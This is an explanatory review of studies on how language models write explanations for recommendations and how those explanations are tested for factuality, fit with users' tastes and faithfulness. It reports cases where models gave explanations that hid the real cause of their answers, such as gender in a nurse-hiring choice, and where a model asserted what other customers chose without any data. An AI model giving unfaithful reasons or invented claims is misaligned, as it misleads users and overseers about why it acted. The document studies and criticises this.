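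Nie and Sun fed the extracted opinions into models that predict star ratings. This reduced the prediction error for all three models they tried, but extraction with less hallucination did not always lead to better predictions. On musical instruments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had less drift than the 8-billion version (6.7% against 11.5%) and higher fidelity (0.99 against 0.91), but the best rating model had a larger mean squared error with the 70-billion version's output (1.143 against 1.096).

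Nie and Sun suggest that mild hallucination can be useful abstraction and that very literal extraction loses variety. But they compare language models that differ in much besides their hallucination rates, and some of the differences in error are tiny. The safer conclusion is that accurate rating predictions are no evidence of accurate extraction. HADSF also stops before the explanation is written, so it can supply cleaner evidence for the explanation but does not check the text itself.

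### RecGPT's pass-or-fail check

A company that shows explanations to millions of customers needs a simpler rule for what to publish. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes the rule used for Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. A language model writes a short caption from the user's interests, the date and information about the product. The prompt includes an instruction to describe the product's own qualities if the product has no reasonable connection to the user's interests, which removes one reason the model might invent a connection.

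An explanation passes only if it is relevant, factual, clear and safe. The report illustrates the failures with a backpack recommended to someone interested in outdoor travel:

| Criterion | Caption that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "Office backpack document carry convenience" | Ignores the interest in outdoor travel |
| Factuality | "Bag cutproof fireproof lasts forever" | Makes exaggerated, false claims |
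| Clarity | "Bag bag good bag buy bag good" | Repeats itself and makes no sense |
| Safety | "MsZhang time-limited offer bag quick buy" | Reveals a name and pressures the customer |

The engineers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then on its own explanations. They kept only examples that met the standard. Human evaluators passed 30.0% of the Qwen3 model's explanations before this training and 95.8% after it, compared with 92.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

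Training clearly taught the model to meet the company's standard, but the report gives no separate results for factuality. The untuned model's failures may have been mostly false claims, or mostly clumsy or irrelevant captions. The style of the captions also makes the factuality test easier to pass. In the backpack example, the passing caption calls the bag a companion for journeys through mountains and rivers, which leaves little to verify. A caption that stated the bag's weight and capacity would be more useful, but it would also contain more claims that could be false.

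Taobao prepares captions in advance for pairs of interests and products and looks them up when needed, because writing one for every user and product during a visit would take too long. A company that works this way can check a caption's claims before any customer reads them. The engineers also trained a language model to apply the criteria, which raised its agreement with human evaluators on explanations from 57% to 90%.

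*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) says that longer use showed the first version's explanations often repeated generic phrases and did not respond to seasons or current events. The engineers added timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness to the criteria. Under this stricter standard, human evaluators rated 36.0% of the first version's explanations as high quality and 40.7% of the second's. These figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier 95.8%, but they suggest that many captions that passed the first check gave customers little information. The informativeness criterion encourages more specific claims, which makes the factuality check more important. Attractiveness, which the report defines partly as persuasive power, may reduce accuracy, since an exaggerated claim can be more persuasive than an accurate one.

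## Checking whether explanations fit the user and the system's reasons

*Beyond Factual Correctness* gives the example of a viewer who mostly watches warm, funny films and is recommended an acclaimed prison drama. The film's themes of hope and redemption may make it a reasonable choice, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which this viewer usually avoids. The example shows that an explanation can be true of the item without fitting the user. Statement precision and recall would miss this problem because they compare the explanation with reviews of the item.

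The explanation may also misreport why the system chose the film. The system may have recommended it because people with similar histories watched it, and its depiction of suffering may have played no part. A reason can appeal to the user without having influenced the recommendation, and the real reason may put the user off. Checking an explanation against the user's tastes therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what led the system to recommend the item.

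### How PURE selects its evidence

*Beyond Factual Correctness* attributes most of the mismatch between explanations and users' tastes to facts that apply to many items. Systems that retrieve facts before writing tend to pick the best-connected ones, such as a broad genre, which are accurate but impersonal. The paper's system, PURE, filters the facts before a language model writes the explanation.

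PURE takes its facts from a knowledge graph, a network that links items to attributes such as their authors, genres and subjects. A path can connect something the user liked to the recommended item. For example, it could lead from *Little Women* through "coming-of-age story" to the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*. PURE follows paths of up to three links, because a fourth link noticeably increased factual errors.

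PURE first builds a vector for what the user might want from this particular item. It combines the vectors of items in the user's history, giving more weight to those that resemble the recommended item. Each node *v* in the graph then gets a specificity score for user *u*:

$$I(v,u) = 0.27\,I_{struct}(v) + 0.31\,I_{sem}(v) + 0.42\,I_{pref}(v,u)$$

The first term falls as the node gains links. The second is high when the node's neighbours belong to one subject area instead of many unrelated ones. The third measures how close the node is to the user's vector. If "drama" gets 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60 on these terms, its specificity is 0.29. If "small-town friendship" gets 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90, its specificity is 0.68.

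PURE scores each path by multiplying the average specificity of its nodes by the similarity between the whole path and the user's vector. It selects five paths one at a time, subtracting a penalty from each path's score for similarity to those already selected, so that the explanation doesn't repeat the same point.

The language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, receives this evidence as text that states the facts and learned vectors that preserve how they connect. For a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables*, PURE recommended *Eleanor Oliphant* for its inner growth, subtle humour and human connection. G-Refer, an earlier system that also retrieves facts from a graph, generated an explanation about the stress of modern office life.

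### Measuring the fit with a user's tastes

The paper's measure of preference inconsistency compares each feature an explanation mentions with those the user has praised in past reviews. A feature is consistent if the user has praised it, or if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the average vector of the features the user has praised. The score is the share of inconsistent features in each explanation, averaged over all explanations. An explanation with two inconsistent features out of four scores 50%.

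The table shows this share beside the share of features that are not among the item's known attributes. MAPLE is an earlier system that generates reviews covering several aspects of an item. All the systems use the same Llama model.

| System | Books: inconsistent | Books: not factual | Films: inconsistent | Films: not factual | Yelp: inconsistent | Yelp: not factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
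| G-Refer | 45.5% | 11.2% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 55.2% | 18.6% |
| MAPLE | 42.1% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 32.4% |
| PURE, no filtering of paths | 38.5% | 11.5% | 32.2% | 9.5% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| PURE, direct facts only | 34.5% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 8.8% | 39.5% | 6.8% |
| PURE | 16.8% | 9.8% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 7.3% |

G-Refer's results on books and films show that getting most facts right does not ensure a good fit with the user. Filtering the paths roughly halved PURE's inconsistency without increasing factual errors. The version limited to direct facts, without longer paths, made slightly fewer factual errors on books and Yelp, but its explanations fitted users' tastes much less well.

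The measure compares features only with things the user has praised, so a feature the user has never mentioned can fail in the same way as one the user hates. A disliked feature can also pass if its vector is close enough to the average. A score of 16.8% therefore does not mean that 16.8% of the features contradicted users' tastes.

Human judgements give the measure some support. Fifteen graduate students compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 cases, with three students judging each case, and chose the explanation that better fitted the user's past reviews. The measure's results matched their choices in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in 93% on average excluding ties. This comparison of two systems shows that the measure can be used to identify which explanation fits better, but not that its percentages are accurate.

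PURE selects paths that are specific and suit the user, but it does not test whether the fact on a path affected the item's ranking. An explanation with perfect scores for specificity and fit could therefore give a reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

### Writing from the features behind a prediction

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) try to keep explanations faithful by calculating the reasons before a language model puts them into words. Their system first uses GPT-4.1 mini to extract users' needs and items' features from reviews, then groups similar phrases. For each group, it records how often the phrases occur in reviews by the user or about the item, and the sum of the accompanying ratings. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.

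FIRE then uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each number contributed to the prediction. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. Suppose the predicted chance that a user likes a hotel is 60% without any information, 70% given only that the hotel is clean, 60% given only that the user cares about cleanliness, and 90% given both. Knowing that the hotel is clean adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 20. The user's concern for cleanliness adds 0 or 20, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full rise of 30 points.

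The features with the largest values, positive or negative, go into a prompt with the predicted opinion. A language model uses at most five of these features to write an explanation of 20 to 30 words, which should connect a user need to a feature of the item.

This limits the language model to reasons that affected the prediction, but the text can still distort them. The prompt, as Sani and colleagues describe it, contains the features' names and the overall prediction, but not whether each feature raised or lowered that prediction. The text could therefore present a feature that counted against a hotel as a reason to like it.

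The published results do not measure how often this happens. Sani and colleagues compared the needs and features in each explanation with those in the user's own review, for hotels, films and restaurants. FIRE matched the user's need in 50% to 57% of cases and the item's feature in 24% to 50%. The best earlier system, PRAG, which retrieves sentences from past reviews, reached 46% to 50% for needs and 22% to 36% for features, and did better than FIRE on restaurant features. If the predictor relied on a hotel's cleanliness but the guest wrote about the boat to town, a faithful explanation would score badly on this comparison. A direct test of faithfulness would compare the explanation with the SHAP values.

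Requiring explanations to name both a user need and an item feature can also conflict with faithfulness. When the most influential inputs all concerned the user, FIRE's explanations named no item feature. Sani and colleagues count these explanations as failures, but adding a feature that hardly influenced the prediction would make them less faithful.

FIRE explains a small predictor whose inputs have readable names. A language model's calculations have no such inputs, so FIRE cannot explain why the model wrote one title instead of another.

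### Changing the input to test a stated reason

Researchers can test an explanation without access to the model's calculations by changing part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. The applicants, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, had different strengths. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits, but never gender.

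In the full test, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. If $x$ is the original question and $x'$ a version with concept *C* changed, the causal effect of *C* is the average KL divergence between the answers to the two:

$$CE(x, C) = \text{average over } x' \text{ of } D_{KL}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x') \,\|\, P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

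Swapping the nurses' genders changed the split between the two applicants from 26/74 to 70/30, an effect of about 0.42, where 0 means the concept made no difference.

The test also records how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. For gender, the rate was 0%. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects on the answer and these citation rates. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that change the answer. Because one question contains only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

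The test used question answering, not recommendation, and covered three models from 2024 or earlier. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

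Explanations can score high and still omit an important influence on the answer. GPT-3.5 was asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was "generally incompetent". It scored 0.72 because its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had the largest effect on its answers. But the men's wealth had an effect three-quarters as large, and only 2% of the explanations mentioned it. The effects of individual concepts are therefore more informative than the overall score.

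Recommendations for groups provide some evidence of a similar mismatch. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) compared language models' recommendations with standard rules for combining the members' ratings. The recommendations tended to resemble those produced by adding the ratings, while the explanations described averaging them. This may be a minor error, since adding and averaging produce the same order if every member has rated every item. Some explanations also mentioned the similarity of the users or the diversity of the list, which are quite different reasons.

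### Removing films from a user's history

Changing one thing at a time works less well on a long history. If a user has watched 30 comedies, removing one may not affect the recommendation, even if the comedies together are the reason for it. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) therefore removed sets of films until the top recommendation dropped out of the top five. They used MovieLens data and a conventional recommender.

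This took 10 to 21 films on average, depending on the method for choosing which to remove. SHAP needed the most, and for 24% of users it failed within the limit of 50 films. ACCENT needed half as many and failed for 1%. Cahlik and colleagues similarly criticize FIRE for identifying features associated with the prediction without testing what happens when those features change. Their results do not show that FIRE's SHAP values are poor, because FIRE uses a different kind of model and different inputs.

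A list of 20 films is a cumbersome explanation, so a language model summarises it in a phrase such as "because you watched comedy and drama films from the 1990s". The model receives only the genres and years of the removed films and of a sample of the remaining ones. Cahlik and colleagues measure a phrase's correctness as the share of removed films it describes, and its informativeness as that share minus the share of remaining films it describes. A phrase that fits half of the removed films and a tenth of the remaining ones has a correctness of 0.50 and an informativeness of 0.40.

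Average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 across the methods and language models, and informativeness only from 0.07 to 0.22. Training the models on preferences (DPO) improved both in most cases, but a typical summary still left out about half or more of the films that supported the recommendation and also fitted many irrelevant ones.

A well-written explanation could still describe the wrong films. The phrase "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" passed the check for linguistic quality, but its informativeness was −0.20, meaning that it described the remaining films better than the removed ones. A user who read the phrase would have no way of noticing this mismatch.

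### People and language models as judges

Asking people to rate explanations is a common alternative to these tests. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* shows that such ratings may reveal little about whether an explanation is true. The researchers used a film recommender that finds items through a knowledge graph, so they knew the path behind each recommendation. They had a language model write explanations from 18 prompts. Some prompts contained the path and some contained films the user had watched, but others contained neither. Without this information, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre.

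Fourteen language models rated all the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction. For five of the prompts, 216 people rated a sample of the explanations on the same scale. The table shows the average ratings.

| What the prompt contained besides the film's title | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| User is a layperson; aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
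| The same, plus viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| User is a layperson; viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations that could not be truthful about either the user or the system. Both groups gave the lowest ratings to the only explanations based on the system's real reason. The three prompts that included a viewing history let the model be accurate about the user, but it still had to guess why the system had chosen the film.

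The path-based explanations averaged about 28 words, far fewer than the others, and both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher. A longer explanation of the true path might have done better, so these ratings don't prove that people prefer false explanations.

Neither the people nor the language models agreed much among themselves on individual ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.11 among people who rated the same type of explanation. It reached 0.21 among the large open models and was lower among the small and proprietary ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The language models agreed more about which explanations were better than about the exact ratings, so they may be useful for narrowing down drafts before a study with people.

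The type of explanation also changed every language model's average rating of recommendation quality, although the recommended films were the same. DeepSeek V3.1's average ranged from 1.33 to 3.11. A language model that judges recommendations should therefore do so without seeing the explanations.

The researchers warn that neither people nor language models reliably detect false content, and recommend checking the facts separately. The ratings support the recommendation more strongly than the warning, because nobody asked the raters to look for false statements. The participants also judged recommendations made for other people. Someone reading about their own history would probably notice a film they had never watched, but would still not know whether a true statement about their tastes was the system's real reason for a recommendation.

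### True explanations written to steer a choice

A company can also choose which true statements to present based on which will influence the customer. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested this with 529 people who chose an instant coffee or a hotel. Each person stated their preferences and received four recommendations that matched their highest-ranked features equally well. Two of the four had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key hotel certificate.

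All the explanations described how the item matched the person's preferences. For the two greener items, three of the four groups also saw a sustainability badge and a sentence about the attribute. One group read a plain statement of the attribute. Another read about its benefits, for example that the certificate means the hotel helps preserve the planet for future generations. The third read that many other customers had chosen the item because of the attribute.

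Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, and GPT-5.2 checked whether the verified attribute supported each environmental claim. The attribute supported the claim in 99.2% of cases. The six other claims slightly overstated the attribute, for instance by turning "recyclable" into "will be recycled". Two researchers independently checked 59 of the explanations, and each agreed with GPT-5.2 on at least 98% of them.

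| Text about the greener items | Share choosing a greener item |
|---|---|
| No environmental information | 51% |
| Plain statement | 54% |
| Benefits of the attribute | 69% |
| Other customers' choices | 67% |

The plain statement had no significant effect on choices, while the other two versions roughly doubled the odds of a greener choice. The badge cannot explain this difference because all three groups saw it. People who read the plain statement rated the explanations as more useful than those who saw no environmental information, so ratings alone would not have reliably shown which text changed choices. The choices were hypothetical, and the effect may be smaller when people spend their own money.

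Halimeh and colleagues report no fact check of the explanations' claims about other customers. The model had to include an observation about what similar customers "actually did", but the prompt contained only the person's preferences and the item's attributes. The model had no sales or booking records to support such observations, including the claim in one example that many travellers had picked a hotel because of its Green Key certificate. The version about benefits is better evidence that a company can steer choices without inventing facts, though its phrases about preserving the planet are hard to verify.

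The explanations also said that the system recommended the greener items for their environmental attributes. This was only partly faithful, because the recommender reserved two of the four places for greener items but scored items only on people's stated preferences, which did not include sustainability. The explanations did not disclose that they were meant to encourage greener choices. A company could use the same method to promote its most profitable products without making any false statements about them. Halimeh and colleagues argue that services should disclose such a purpose, and cite earlier studies in which nudges often kept working after disclosure, but they did not test disclosure themselves.
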